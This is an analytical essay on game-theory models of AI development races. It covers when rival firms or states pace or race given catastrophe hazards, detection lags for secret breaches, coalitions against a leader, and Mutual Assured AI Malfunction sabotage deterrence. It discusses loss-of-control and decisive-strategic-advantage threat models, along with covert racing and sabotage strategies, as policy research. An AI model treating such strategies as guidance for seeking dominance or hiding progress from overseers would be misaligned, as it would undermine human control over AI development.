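Fudenberg and Koh first study strategies that depend only on where the two firms and the threshold now stand, not on who did what earlier. Under the racing strategy, a firm always goes at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, firms that are tied at the threshold keep level with it, a firm that is behind races until it catches up, and a firm that is ahead does whatever is best for it given that response. Which of these is an equilibrium depends on the hazard. The last column takes invented values of *g* = 0.4, α = 0.15 and β = 0.05:

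| Hazard | Equilibrium | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Racing only | Below 6% a year |
| Between the two limits | Racing and pacing | 6% to 9% a year |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Pacing only | Above 9% a year |

The lower limit comes from comparing the outcome when both firms race with the outcome when both pace. Profits grow by 10% a year if both race and by 4% if both pace, so racing adds six percentage points of growth but exposes the firms to the hazard. If the hazard is constant, both firms are better off pacing when it is at least 6% a year, whatever the discount rate. If the hazard instead rises as the firms move further above the threshold, patience also favours pacing.

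A hazard of 6% a year adds up to a 45% chance of disaster within ten years. Both firms would still prefer racing at a hazard just below 6%, because in the model a disaster costs them only their future profits. Fudenberg and Koh acknowledge that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to everyone else. Even so, a danger the public would find intolerable may not be enough to make companies want to slow down, and the problem is worse in a fast-growing industry. If racing added 60 percentage points of growth a year, firms would still prefer it at a hazard just below 60%.

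Faster safety research lowers both limits. At *g* = 0.7 they fall to 3% and 4.5%, because the threshold moves quickly and firms give up less growth by staying level with it.

### Why preferring to pace together is not enough

At a hazard of 8%, both firms prefer joint pacing to joint racing. Suppose, however, that each had to choose a speed at the start and keep it forever. With a discount rate of 12%, the model's formulas give these values, in multiples of current yearly profit and with A's first:

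| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 12.5, 12.5 | 5.3, 14.3 |
| **A races** | 14.3, 5.3 | 10, 10 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If B paces, A gains by racing, because its profits then grow at 13% a year, which more than makes up for the danger. The comparison between 12.5 and 10 assumes both firms change speed together, but each would gain by racing alone, so joint pacing is not an equilibrium here.

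Pacing becomes an equilibrium because the firms can respond to each other. If B starts racing as soon as A does, A gets close to 10 from its breach instead of 14.3, so it does worse than the 12.5 it had from pacing. B's threat is believable because, once A is racing, B gets 10 by racing too and only 5.3 by continuing to pace. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if strategies can depend on past conduct, the threat to race forever after any breach sustains permanent pacing whenever joint pacing is worth at least as much as joint racing. The proof covers hazards up to the upper limit and assumes that each firm sees the other's capability immediately.

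The table also shows why racing remains an equilibrium between 6% and 9%. If B races anyway, A gains no safety by slowing down, because the more capable firm determines the danger for both. A small head start doesn't solve this. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm slightly ahead of a rival that never slows can gain a short safe period by holding back until the rival catches up. Doing so is worth 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit flow, against 0.3448 from racing at once, so the firm races even though the difference is only about 1.5%.

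Above the upper limit, racing at every opportunity is no longer an equilibrium. While the leader is ahead, its own restraint keeps both firms safe, and avoiding the danger for a time is worth more to it than the lead it gives up.

Firms may refuse a late slowdown even if they would have kept to one that started early. If two tied firms are already above the threshold, they have to stop completely until safety catches up, and the capability they have already built stays dangerous while they wait. With the numbers above and a constant 8% hazard, they gain from stopping only if the wait is shorter than about two years. If it is longer, both prefer to keep racing.

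The safest agreement is not always the most profitable. For some settings, Fudenberg and Koh construct an equilibrium where the firms take turns at risky development and both earn more than they would by pacing. So rivals who have learned to cooperate might do so for purposes other than safety.

### When rivals learn of a breach late

Companies use and improve models internally before they release them, so a rival may not see a breach when it happens. Fudenberg and Koh add a lag between the development of a model and its deployment, when it becomes visible. A firm that secretly races builds up a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival can respond, and the longer the lag, the more that lead is worth. In the running example, the longest lag at which pacing survives is:

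| Hazard per year | Longest lag |
|---|---|
| 6.1% | 5 months |
| 6.5% | 2.2 years |
| 7% | 4.8 years |
| 8% | 12.5 years |
| 9% or more | Any |

When the danger is below 6%, no detection lag is short enough to sustain the agreement. Close to 6%, a lag of half a year is already too long. When the danger is high, slow detection does little damage, unlike in the cartel, because a developer that cheats unnoticed is still exposed to disaster.

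The long lags in the lower rows come from slow growth in the example. If every rate were ten times as high, the lags would be a tenth as long, and the 2.2-year lag would be less than three months. The model also assumes that a hidden system earns nothing and endangers nobody until it is deployed. If a developer could use the system to speed up its own research, a secret breach would be worth more than these figures suggest. If the system could cause a disaster inside the company, a breach would also be more dangerous for the developer that cheated. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to show their internal progress early, for instance to an outside evaluator. Whether such checks can work is a separate, technical question.

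An earlier model, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), assumes that a firm that stops can never restart, and that the danger comes from advancing a technology rather than from having it. A firm that stops is safe once its rival stops too, but until the rival learns of the stop, the firm loses ground while the danger continues. If the rival takes long enough to learn of it, a firm never gains by stopping first, and racing until disaster strikes is an equilibrium. This can happen even when both firms would rather stop together.

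Faster news removes that outcome but tempts each firm to wait until its rival has stopped. Waiting does the most harm when a firm suspects that its rival would never stop. In the paper's numerical example, when news takes two periods on average, two firms can agree to stop at once if each thinks there is at least about a 9% chance that the other is willing to stop. If the average delay falls to 1.25 periods, the required chance rises to about 11%, because a firm now risks less by waiting for proof. But the chance at which a firm would stop first without an agreement falls from about 17% to 13%. These percentages are low because the example is extremely dangerous, with a disaster expected within about one period of racing. Better monitoring can therefore undermine a simultaneous stop while making it easier for one firm to stop first.

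### Whose recklessness causes the disaster

Two models of competition between states reach different conclusions about whether a state should ever hold back alone. Much of the disagreement comes from their different assumptions about which side's haste causes the damage.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, models two countries that each choose a baseline or an accelerated programme. Exactly one of them will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. The country that builds it gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of building it. A country on the baseline programme facing an accelerated rival has a smaller chance, *x*. If either country accelerates,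 both lose *c*, which stands for the risks of misuse, war and loss of control.

A country that accelerates alone gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and loses *c*. With invented values of *A* = 100, *B* = 40 and *x* = 0.3, the gain is 12. If *c* is 8, accelerating is better whatever the rival does, and the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is 20, neither wants to accelerate as long as the other does not. But joint acceleration is also an equilibrium, however large *c* is, because once a rival accelerates, a country loses *c* anyway and holding back only reduces its chance of being first. In this model, fear of disaster can therefore lead a country to hold back only if it expects its rival to do the same.

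*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) assumes instead that only the winner's precautions matter. Two states each choose whether to race for superintelligence or pause. If the winner has raced, there is a 15% chance of losing control. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, and if control is lost, both states lose *C*. A state that pauses while its rival races might still win, and its win would be safe, so even a one-sided pause reduces the danger.

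For the case in which the loser gets nothing (*W* = 1) and luck plays a small part, their formulas give these ranges of *C*:

| Outcome | States level | One state 0.2 ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.4 |
| Both race or both pause, depending on trust | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never |
| Leader pauses, laggard races | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

A *C* of 1.6 means that losing control is 1.6 times as bad as winning safely is good. Anyone who thinks human extinction is at stake would put *C* far above 9, and at that level both states would pause without needing to trust each other. A government that thinks mainly of accidents it could recover from might put *C* below 1.

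In the second column, the leader pauses alone over a wide range. It normally wins 88% of the time, and still wins 62% if it pauses while the laggard races. The overall chance of losing control falls from 15% to less than 6%. The leader pauses because avoiding that danger matters more to it than keeping its full lead, while the laggard races because the leader's restraint gives it a real chance of winning.

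Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as harmful, so a moratorium may be closer than critics think. They cite expert statements, opinion polls and the creation of government AI safety institutes. This evidence shows that concern grew, but not whether any government puts *C* at 1 or at 9, and the answer to their question depends on that value. The 15% figure is also a judgement based on surveys. At 5%, level states would need a *C* of 2.9, rather than 1.6, before they could agree to pause. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which published a call for a prohibition on superintelligence.

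Neither of these models contains a slowdown in the ordinary sense. One country always builds AGI in the RAND model, even if both choose the baseline. In Roussel and colleagues' formulas, one state wins even when both pause, so a pause amounts to taking full precautions. Roussel and colleagues describe one of their variables as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in the formulas it only makes luck more important, much like low decisiveness in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model.

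Fudenberg and Koh assume that the danger depends on whichever developer is most capable at the time, which puts their assumption between the other two. A leader can keep everyone safe, but only while it leads. The RAND assumption seems closest to reality for misuse and accidents, which any developer near the frontier could cause. The winner's precautions would matter most if the main danger came from a single system much more powerful than the rest.

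### When one breach can win for good

In the cartel and in Fudenberg and Koh's models, a firm that breaks the agreement may gain a lead, but its rivals can always respond by racing. If the lead gave the firm a decisive strategic advantage, enough to overpower all its rivals, no retaliation would follow, so the threat of it would not deter firms from breaking the agreement.

Abraham and colleagues include this possibility in a repeated version of their game. In each round, AGI arrives with a probability of 1 − *p*, and the game then ends. The countries keep to the baseline programme as long as neither has accelerated, and both accelerate forever after a breach. If earnings along the way are the same at either speed, their condition for keeping the agreement simplifies to

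*c* > (1 − *p*)(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*)

A breach improves a country's odds only if AGI arrives in that round, before the other country responds. The cost *c* will come sooner or later, because both countries accelerate after a breach. With a gain of 12 and a cost of 4, a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma, but in the repeated game the agreement holds if the chance that AGI arrives before the rival responds is less than one third.

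Suppose the race has a 10% chance of ending each quarter. The agreement holds if a country discovers a breach after one quarter, but fails if discovery takes four, because by then there is a 34% chance that the race has already ended. Lengthening the lag from one period to four can also break the cartel, but here the reason is that there may be nobody left to retaliate.

Developers who think that AGI is near therefore need faster detection than those who think it is decades away. Rivals may also disagree about how near it is, and the one that expects it soonest has the strongest reason to cheat. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries hold the same beliefs, and that accelerating changes who reaches AGI first but not when it arrives. If accelerating also made AGI arrive sooner, the race would be more likely to end before anyone could retaliate.

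When retaliation is no longer possible, only the harm a cheater would suffer from its own cheating can deter it. Roussel and colleagues' game is played only once, so no one can retaliate, and the states in it pause only because they fear losing control. An agreement based on that fear could survive even if cheating were detected slowly, but both sides would have to believe in the danger.

### The developer who stays outside

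A developer outside a pact may determine how long the pact is worth keeping. Suppose two leaders slow to *g* = 0.4, the same illustrative value as before, while an outsider continues at full speed. The outsider gains 0.6 of a year's progress on them each year. If it starts four to nine months behind, as the estimates for Chinese developers suggest, it catches up in seven to 15 months. If the leaders stopped altogether, the outsider would catch up in four to nine months.

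These times are for an outsider that can move as fast as the leaders did before the pact. A shortage of chips would slow it down, as would a lack of new American models to learn from if it depends on distillation. The leaders could use the time to speed up safety research, which would raise *g* and reduce what they lose by pacing, but would not stop the outsider.

Once the outsider catches up, the outcome depends on what it wants. If it races past the safety threshold, the danger returns for everyone and the leaders' restraint no longer makes them safer. They would then resume racing, having given up their lead. Expecting this can damage the pact well before it happens. Ivaldi and colleagues observe that when a cartel's members expect new firms to enter, the threat of retaliation is weaker, because a cheat would lose only profits that are going to disappear anyway. Members of an AI pact would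 face the same problem if they expected an outsider to end it within the year.

A known end date is worse still, because cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma collapses if the players know how many rounds there are, as Abraham and colleagues point out. Nobody has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so nobody has anything to lose by cheating in the one before it, and so on back to the first. This applies only if the members would rather cheat than cooperate in a single round. If they fear the disaster enough that each would keep to the agreed pace as long as the other did, the pact can last until the outsider arrives.

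The outsider may also stop when it catches up. Under Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, the firm that is behind races until it is level, and then both pace. The leader slows down knowing that it will lose its lead, because a permanently safe market is worth more to it. For the US and China, such an agreement would require American developers to let their Chinese rivals catch up. Amodei's limit on a slowdown, the size of the American lead, is supposed to prevent that. Whether catching up ends the slowdown or makes a joint one possible depends on what the outsider would do once it was level, which no one can learn from a measured gap or a benchmark score.

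Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* extends a two-firm result to any number of firms by assuming that, beyond a certain level of capability, the danger is great enough that a firm would prefer to stop even if it were the only one still racing. When two firms are left, either can stop knowing that the other will see it and do the same, and the same reasoning applies to larger numbers. The technology then never goes beyond that level. But every firm must see every stop immediately and know that the others are rational. The argument fails if even one developer thinks the danger is imaginary.

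### What the two-player models leave out

Apart from that extension, all of these AI models have two players. They can show how great enough danger or quick enough detection would let two rivals hold back, but not whether a pact between Anthropic and OpenAI would survive competition from Google, or how many Chinese developers would have to join. Abraham and colleagues and Roussel and colleagues both list adding players as future work. Roussel and colleagues expect that adding states would leave less room for a moratorium, but they base this on Armstrong and colleagues' race model, not on a result of their own.

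The cartel condition supports the same conclusion, but it is an unreliable guide to how much each extra rival matters. It assumes that a cheat takes the whole profit, whereas a developer that accelerates may only improve its odds of being first. Suppose that in the RAND example an accelerating country is 7/3 times as likely to be first as each rival on the baseline programme. Against one such rival, it raises its chance from 50% to 70% and gains 12. Against two, it gains 12.3, and against four, 10.1. By this measure, the temptation to cheat hardly changes with the number of rivals.

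Larger groups face other difficulties that two developers do not. If each rival has an independent 90% chance of being willing to stop, a developer with one rival can be 90% confident that it is willing, but a developer with five can be only 59% confident that all of them are. Breaches are also harder to attribute in a larger group. If one of two developers sees signs of a breach, it knows the other is responsible, but among six, a leaked result or an unexplained purchase of chips might point to any of several companies. Each developer may also prefer to leave retaliation to someone else, because racing in response is dangerous and those that don't retaliate still benefit from the deterrence.

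Two-player models also cannot represent coalitions, such as the side deal in the three-developer example, and none of the conditions above tests for them. The threat to race after any breach deters a developer from cheating alone, but it may not deter a group that expects to stay ahead of the other developers by working together.

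## Models of conflict: whether it pays to attack rivals one at a time

A coalition, or one strong developer, could attack its rivals as well as outpace them. "Attack" here covers preventive sabotage (damaging a rival's project to stop it from gaining a lead), the use of force by states, and commercial exclusion, in which a company uses contracts to keep customers or suppliers away from a rival. These differ greatly in method and harm, but in each case an attacker with several rivals has to decide whether to attack them together or one at a time, and any rivals not yet under attack have to decide whether to help those that are.

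### Beating rivals in turn

Frederick Lanchester's combat equations are the classic model of whether to attack rivals one at a time. They assume that every unit on each side can aim at any unit on the other, so each side loses units at a rate proportional to the number of enemy units still fighting. *Optimal allocation in combat models with multiple battlefields* (2026) derives the resulting square law, which says that if two equally effective sides start with A and B units and A is larger, the winner finishes with √(A² − B²) units.

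Suppose a leader of strength 10 has three rivals of strength 5 (the numbers are invented and don't represent real developers). If it fights them one at a time, it has 8.7 left after beating the first, 7.1 after the second and 5 after the third. If the three fight together, they have 15² against its 10² and win easily.

*Lanchester combat models* (MacKay, 2005) gives the general rule that a force fighting in N separate parts has only 1/N of its fighting strength. A leader must be more than three times as strong as each of three equal rivals to beat them together, but only about 1.7 times as strong (the square root of three) to beat them one at a time.

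A defence pact changes the result by making the rivals fight together. It doesn't have to work perfectly, because the rivals can lose one member and still win:

| When the remaining rivals unite | Their strength | Leader's strength | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any attack | 15 | 10 | Rivals win with 11.2 left |
| After one has fallen | 10 | 8.7 | Rivals win with 5 left |
| After two have fallen | 5 | 7.1 | Leader wins with 5 left |

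Shared warning of attacks can therefore be nearly as good as a pact, if the warning comes before the second attack. A secret side deal undermines both. If the leader persuades one rival to stand aside, the other two have a combined 10 against the leader's 10, and both sides are ruined in a fight that the three rivals would have won together.

These results all depend on the square law. In hand-to-hand fighting, or when both sides fire at random into an area, strength grows in proportion to numbers, not to their square. Under this linear law, a leader of strength 10 that fights three rivals of strength 5 one at a time beats the first, and then it and the second destroy each other, leaving the third with 5. If the three rivals fight together, they also finish with 5, so it makes no difference whether the leader fights them separately or all at once.

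MacKay finds that the square law fits data from real battles poorly, and suggests that good records tend to come from battles that were a series of small engagements. In a more general version of the model, strength grows as numbers raised to some power, which is 2 in the square law and 1 in the linear law. Figures that MacKay quotes from Hartley's analysis of a range of battles imply a power of 0.7. When the power is below 1, beating rivals together takes less strength than beating them one at a time. At 0.7, a leader would need a strength of 24 to beat the three rivals in turn but only a little over 15 to beat them together. Fits to single battles vary so much that MacKay thinks this kind of model is of little use for predicting any one of them. The case for attacking rivals one at a time therefore depends on an assumption about how strength adds up, which needs checking before anyone applies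 the argument elsewhere.

### The rival that stays out

A leader with a smaller advantage has to worry about the rival it isn't fighting. Suppose the square law holds and A has strength 5, while B and C have 4 each. A can beat B, but would then have only 3 left against C's 4. C therefore deters A from attacking B, even if it has made no promises. A would need a strength above about 5.7 to beat both in turn.

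This protection is weaker if A can recover before C acts, or if A gains from its victory. If A could take over more than a quarter of B's original strength, it would end the fight stronger than C.

C can help B or wait. If it helps, the two have 8 against A's 5 and finish with 6.2, or 3.1 each. If it waits and then attacks the weakened A, it finishes with 2.6 but has no rivals left. C might prefer either outcome, so B can't count on its help. A pact that C would lose something by breaking gives B more assurance.

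B must also consider whether its allies might join an attack on it. *Networks of Military Alliances, Wars, and International Trade* (2014) calls a country vulnerable if an aggressor and some of the aggressor's allies can defeat it and those of its allies who have not joined the attack. A secret deal between A and C makes B vulnerable. Together A and C have 9 against B's 4, and they have 8.1 left after the fight. If they share the losses in proportion, A has 4.5 and C has 3.6, so C is left alone against a stronger A. C should refuse the deal unless something stops A from attacking it next, or C fears that B is about to accept the same offer.

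### The three-way duel

In Lanchester's equations the armies simply fight whoever is in front of them. A three-way duel, or truel, adds the choice of target. Amengual and Toral, in *Truels, or the survival of the weakest*, analyse a version in which chance picks who shoots next, and the duel goes on until one player remains. With hit rates of 100%, 80% and 50%, the players' chances of surviving are:

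| Hit rate | Everyone picks targets at random | Everyone aims at the strongest opponent | The two best shots target the worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 43.5% | 29.0% | 43.4% |
| 80% | 34.8% | 34.8% | 48.1% |
| 50% | 21.7% | 36.2% | 8.5% |

In a three-player shooting game, the only Nash equilibrium is for each player to aim at their strongest opponent, which makes the worst shot the most likely to survive. The two weaker players both aim at the best shot without any agreement, because each would rather face the other in the final duel.

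The last column shows the effect of a side deal in which the two best shots agree to eliminate the worst one first. Both gain more than 13 points. But each would gain still more by firing at its partner instead, so the deal fails without a way to punish cheating. Cheating would raise the 80% shot's chance to 54.1% and the 100% shot's to 48.3%.

If the best shooter's lead is large enough, it is still the most likely to survive even when everyone aims at it. With hit rates of 100%, 50% and 30%, the same calculation gives survival chances of 43%, 28% and 29%. Adding players makes the best shooter worse off, since all the others aim at it. In Amengual and Toral's simulations with four players, the best shooters tended to die first.

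If the players in a three-person duel shoot in a fixed order that starts with the worst shot, that player sometimes does best by deliberately missing. *Quantum two and three person duels* points out that the reason is clearest when all three are perfect shots: anyone who kills one opponent immediately becomes the other's target. The same fear keeps A from attacking B when C is watching.

The duellists in these models know exactly who the best shot is, but AI developers may not know which of them is strongest. Anthropic and OpenAI are nearly level, and both have unreleased models. Rivals could target a developer because they overestimate it, or leave it alone because they don't know how capable its unreleased models are.

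### Why threatened rivals unite, and why they often don't

Balance-of-power theorists expect threatened states to join forces against the strongest. Park and Tegmark (2023), in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, model when this works. They focus on a conflict between people whose jobs AI threatens and those who profit from replacing them, but they also apply the model to the Napoleonic Wars. Two sides fight a chain of battles, and each side's chance of winning a battle is proportional to the strength of the part it has fighting. With the strengths used above, 15 for the rivals combined and 10 for the leader, the rivals win the war 60% of the time if united and 47% if they fight as three separate parts. Park and Tegmark prove that complete unity is best against a sufficiently strong opponent.

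Rivals may still not unite. In the model, every member must agree to unite, and each takes an immediate loss for a later benefit. With the 13-point improvement in the example, a rival that values victory at 100 would accept a loss of up to 13 to unite. That limit is lower for a rival that heavily discounts the future, expects the coalition to lose anyway or thinks it isn't one of the leader's targets. Attacking rivals one at a time encourages that last belief, because the leader can tell each remaining rival that the quarrel concerned only the one before.

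An attacker can also adjust the pressure so that its victims have no reason to ally. *Controlling Alliances Through Executing Pressure*, by Khodarinova, Binner and colleagues, models two companies in a prisoner's dilemma and a third that attacks each of them at a level between 0 and 1. In the paper's main example, if both companies are attacked at the same level, an alliance becomes an equilibrium when that level is at least 0.43. An uneven attack raises the threshold for the less heavily attacked company, to 0.46 if the other is attacked at 0.60. When the market is valuable, the attacker does best by attacking both at full strength and accepting that they will ally. In a less valuable market, it does better with levels just under 0.60 for one company and 0.46 for the other, which keeps the two fighting each other and earns the attacker about 3.2, compared with 2 for a full-strength attack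 on an alliance.

The numbers are invented, but they suggest that rivals should not take moderate pressure as a sign of moderate aims, because an attacker may be holding back to keep them from allying. The model also assumes that each company knows how hard the other is being attacked. If they didn't, sharing warnings could correct a false belief that only one of them was a target. But if the attack was uneven, accurate warnings would confirm that one of them had less reason to ally.

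A coalition that beats the leader may then break up. The three rivals finish with a combined strength of 11.2, or 3.7 each. Any two of them now have 7.5 against the third's 3.7 and can eliminate it. Doing so would leave the two with 3.2 each, so the attack is worthwhile only if being rid of a competitor is worth more to them than the strength they lose. Each member can foresee this before the coalition forms, and so has a reason to hold back its own forces and let its partners take the losses, or even to prefer that the leader survive, weakened.

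### Turning the attack towards someone else

A rival can sometimes influence whom an attacker targets. In a Colonel Blotto game, two players divide limited budgets among several contests, and whoever commits more to a contest wins it. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026) reviews a coalitional version in which two players face a common opponent in separate contests. The opponent first divides its budget between the two players, each of whom cares only about its own contests.

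Suppose the opponent has a budget of 10, a strong player has 9, a weak player has 1, and each player's contests are worth 100. Paarporn and Marden use a form of the game in which budgets need to balance only on average. In that game, the opponent sends 7 against the strong player and 3 against the weak one, and the strong player wins 61 and the weak player 17. If the strong player gives 1 unit to the weak player, the opponent sends 6 and 4 instead. The strong player then wins 62.5 and the weak player 25, so both benefit from the gift.

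The gift helps the giver only if the opponent sees it, because it works by drawing the opponent's forces away from the giver. If the opponent didn't notice and still sent 7 and 3, the strong player's winnings would fall to 56. So a leading state that wants to protect itself by helping a weaker ally secure its AI projects may gain more by helping openly than secretly. The attacker in Khodarinova and colleagues' model tries to separate its victims, while here an open transfer between the victims changes how the attacker treats them.

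A player can gain by giving up something the opponent wants, though never by just throwing away part of its budget. Suppose two players and their common opponent each have a budget of 10, and the two players' contests against the opponent are worth 100 and 95 in total. The opponent spends its whole budget against the player with 100, who wins 50, while the other player keeps 95. If the player under attack first gives up contests worth 6, the other player becomes the better target and the opponent attacks it instead. The player that conceded then keeps 94, and the other wins only 47.5.

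A developer that publicly dropped the work its rivals feared most might benefit in the same way, but at the expense of whoever became the next target. This is one reason partners might want a pact against separate concessions.

### Whether the rest could unite against an AI leader

A decisive strategic advantage would let a developer overpower "all" its rivals, which can mean one at a time or all together. Suppose a leading project has 30% of the world's AI computing power and nine others share the rest equally, with just under 8% each. Under the square law, the leader could beat all nine one at a time but not together, because their combined computing power is more than twice its own.

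Whether such an advantage is possible therefore depends largely on whether the projects ranked second to tenth could unite. There are good reasons to doubt that they could. The second to tenth most powerful countries could together overpower the first, but they rarely try, and two or three blocs of similar strength seem more likely than one grand coalition. A research coalition would also have to keep its discoveries from the leader, which is harder for nine organisations than for one because many more people could leak or sell them. In the example, the coalition does 70 units of research for every 30 by the leader. If the leader shares nothing but obtains 57% of the coalition's results, it has access to as much research as the coalition does.

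The coalition may not need to organise, however, because companies already sell each other chips, energy, data and access to their technology. A leader that refuses to sell its technology earns less and can buy less from everyone else, so it should fall behind projects that trade. A project with more computing power than all others combined would already account for a large share of the world's spending on computing equipment, and would look more like a bloc of states than a company.

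Much of this disagreement is about how long a developer would have to hoard its technology. Hoarding is expensive over many years, but investors or a wealthy parent company can fund a project for several years without much revenue. That could be long enough if AI systems quickly speed up AI research. The case for hoarding is stronger for a major state than for a company, because a state can fund a project through taxes and stop its suppliers from trading with rivals.

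Even a large lead in AI might not bring military dominance. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) questions whether the winner of a race could completely dominate the losers. Nuclear weapons are an important obstacle, though some analysts fear that advanced AI could overcome this by finding an adversary's missile submarines or building a missile defence without gaps. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who expects countermeasures to defeat such efforts even if the attacker has superintelligence. They also cite others who expect espionage to make any lead short-lived.

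Rivals may attack even if the sceptics are right, because they respond to what they fear. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) warns that adversaries may be tempted into preventive conflict by the fear of "trampling", which is the US using an AI advantage to threaten another country's survival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that preventive war is especially plausible if the leader can't credibly promise not to dominate others. *Demonstrating Restraint* therefore looks for ways to make restraint visible, including diplomacy, rules for AI systems that protect other countries' sovereignty, and limits on what the chips will run. Such promises face the same difficulty as A's promise to spare C, because the leader has to keep them even after it is strong enough not to need them.

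### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the threat of sabotage could keep any state from seeking dominance through AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that sees a rival attempting this has reason to disable the project whether or not the rival can control its AI. If the rival keeps control, it can dominate everyone else, and if it loses control, everyone is in danger.

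Hendrycks and colleagues describe MAIM as the situation AI superpowers are already in, not a treaty they would have to negotiate. They argue that AI projects are easy to spy on and hard to protect. Putting a large datacentre underground could take three to five times as long as building a normal one, and rivals could interfere during construction. Responses would escalate from spying to covert sabotage, then to open cyberattacks and finally to physical attacks, which Hendrycks and colleagues consider probably unnecessary.

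They also list conditions that states would have to maintain. Each state should know what response to expect, so that it doesn't mistake sabotage for the start of a wider war. States should build large datacentres away from cities and leave them unfortified. They should be able to tell a dangerous project from one that only serves customers. They should also keep advanced chips away from rogue governments and terrorists, because threats may not deter them.

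The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weakest when a state must decide whether to attack. Nuclear retaliation follows a launch, which is unmistakable. Under MAIM, a state has to sabotage its rival's project before the rival reaches its goal, based on a judgement about where the rival's research is heading. The rival could advance in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend transparency and inspections to reduce this uncertainty, though inspections can also show an attacker where to strike.

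Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, doubt that the situation would be stable. Security would have to be strong enough to stop terrorists from stealing a model but weak enough for rival governments to observe and sabotage the project. They think projects are probably highly visible and vulnerable as long as frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but either could change. They rate the risk of war in this situation as high, as they do for an American race for dominance. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt, and the ratings are their own judgements.

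Better security wouldn't necessarily end sabotage. If developers made their projects resistant to spying and cyberattack, rivals might have only physical attacks left. But a government might not believe that another would bomb a datacentre over a forecast. *The Closing Window* (2026) agrees that leaders may be unwilling to commit to force, but suggests that those worried enough to restrain their own AI development would probably be worried enough to enforce restraint on others. That reasoning applies better to fear of losing control of AI than to fear of dominance, because a leader can fear being dominated by a rival's AI without being willing to slow their own AI development.

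The historical evidence for MAIM is mixed. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the US considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, and that Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. Neither attack took place, and both countries became nuclear powers. The Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's enrichment programme did take place, but Iran was much weaker than the AI superpowers that MAIM is meant to restrain.

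### When more than two states can sabotage

According to Hendrycks and colleagues, a state can expect to lose its project if any rival finds the risk unacceptable. This suggests that having more rivals strengthens deterrence. Suppose a bid for dominance costs 30 and is worth 100 if it succeeds, and each rival has an independent 50% chance of stopping it. Against one rival, the bid gains 50 − 30 = 20 on average, so the state makes it. A second rival cuts the chance of success to 25%, and the bid then loses 5 on average.

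A state with more rivals is also more likely to be sabotaged by mistake. If each rival has a 5% chance per year of wrongly deciding that a harmless project is a bid for dominance, the yearly risk of unprovoked sabotage is 5% with one rival and 23% with five. Requiring several states to agree before acting would reduce these errors but also give the target more time.

The calculation also assumes that every rival will act if it can. As with retaliation for a broken slowdown, each state may prefer to leave the risk to another, which game theorists call the volunteer's dilemma. In one example, a single state's action is enough, and acting harms that state a quarter as much as success benefits it. If the states choose independently and with the same probability, the chance that nobody acts is 0.25 raised to the power *n*/(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of states. This is 6% for two states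 and 18% for five, so adding a rival can make sabotage less likely.

A third state may also benefit from a conflict between the other two, as C did. If the US and China kept disabling each other's projects, another country or a company outside their reach could catch up. Fear of this might lead both to hold back. But the third state might also have a reason to provoke the conflict, and a victim with several possible attackers would find it harder to know whom to blame. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that cyberattacks had already compromised its systems, so both sides would expect to win.

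In the Lanchester example, a defence pact protects a weak rival from a stronger attacker, but under MAIM it could shield a project that sabotage was supposed to stop, because an ally has promised to retaliate against saboteurs. To keep MAIM working, a pact would have to exclude bids for dominance, and its members would have to agree on what counts as one.

Sharing warnings generally strengthens deterrence, because a state that learns of a project from an ally has more time to respond. It can also reduce mistakes if the states have independent evidence, but if they all rely on the same faulty report, it spreads one state's mistake to the others.

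Secret side deals undermine deterrence. Suppose one of the two potential saboteurs in the example secretly agrees to spare the project in return for a share of its results. The chance of success rises from 25% to 50%, and the bid becomes worthwhile even though the other state still thinks both threats are in place. With more states, there are more potential partners for such a deal. *The Closing Window* similarly argues that restraint in general becomes harder as AI development spreads, because more governments have to be satisfied and the US and China can no longer settle matters themselves and bring their allies along.

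### Exclusion through separate deals

Companies can attack rivals one at a time without sabotaging anything. Segal and Whinston (2000), commenting on the earlier economics article *Naked Exclusion*, showed how an established seller can keep out a competitor by signing exclusive contracts with customers one after another. This works when the competitor needs a minimum number of customers to cover its costs.

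Suppose a seller has three customers. A newcomer can enter only if at least two of them are free to buy from it, and each free customer would then save 10. If the newcomer stays out, the seller earns 6 from each customer, or 18 in total. To keep the newcomer out, the seller must sign two customers to exclusive contracts. Compensating both for their lost savings would cost 20, more than the seller would earn.

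The seller can keep the newcomer out for half as much by approaching the customers in turn. It has to pay the first customer the full 10 to sign. The second customer then knows that if it refuses, the seller will pay the third 10 to sign instead. Since the newcomer will stay out either way, the second customer accepts almost nothing.

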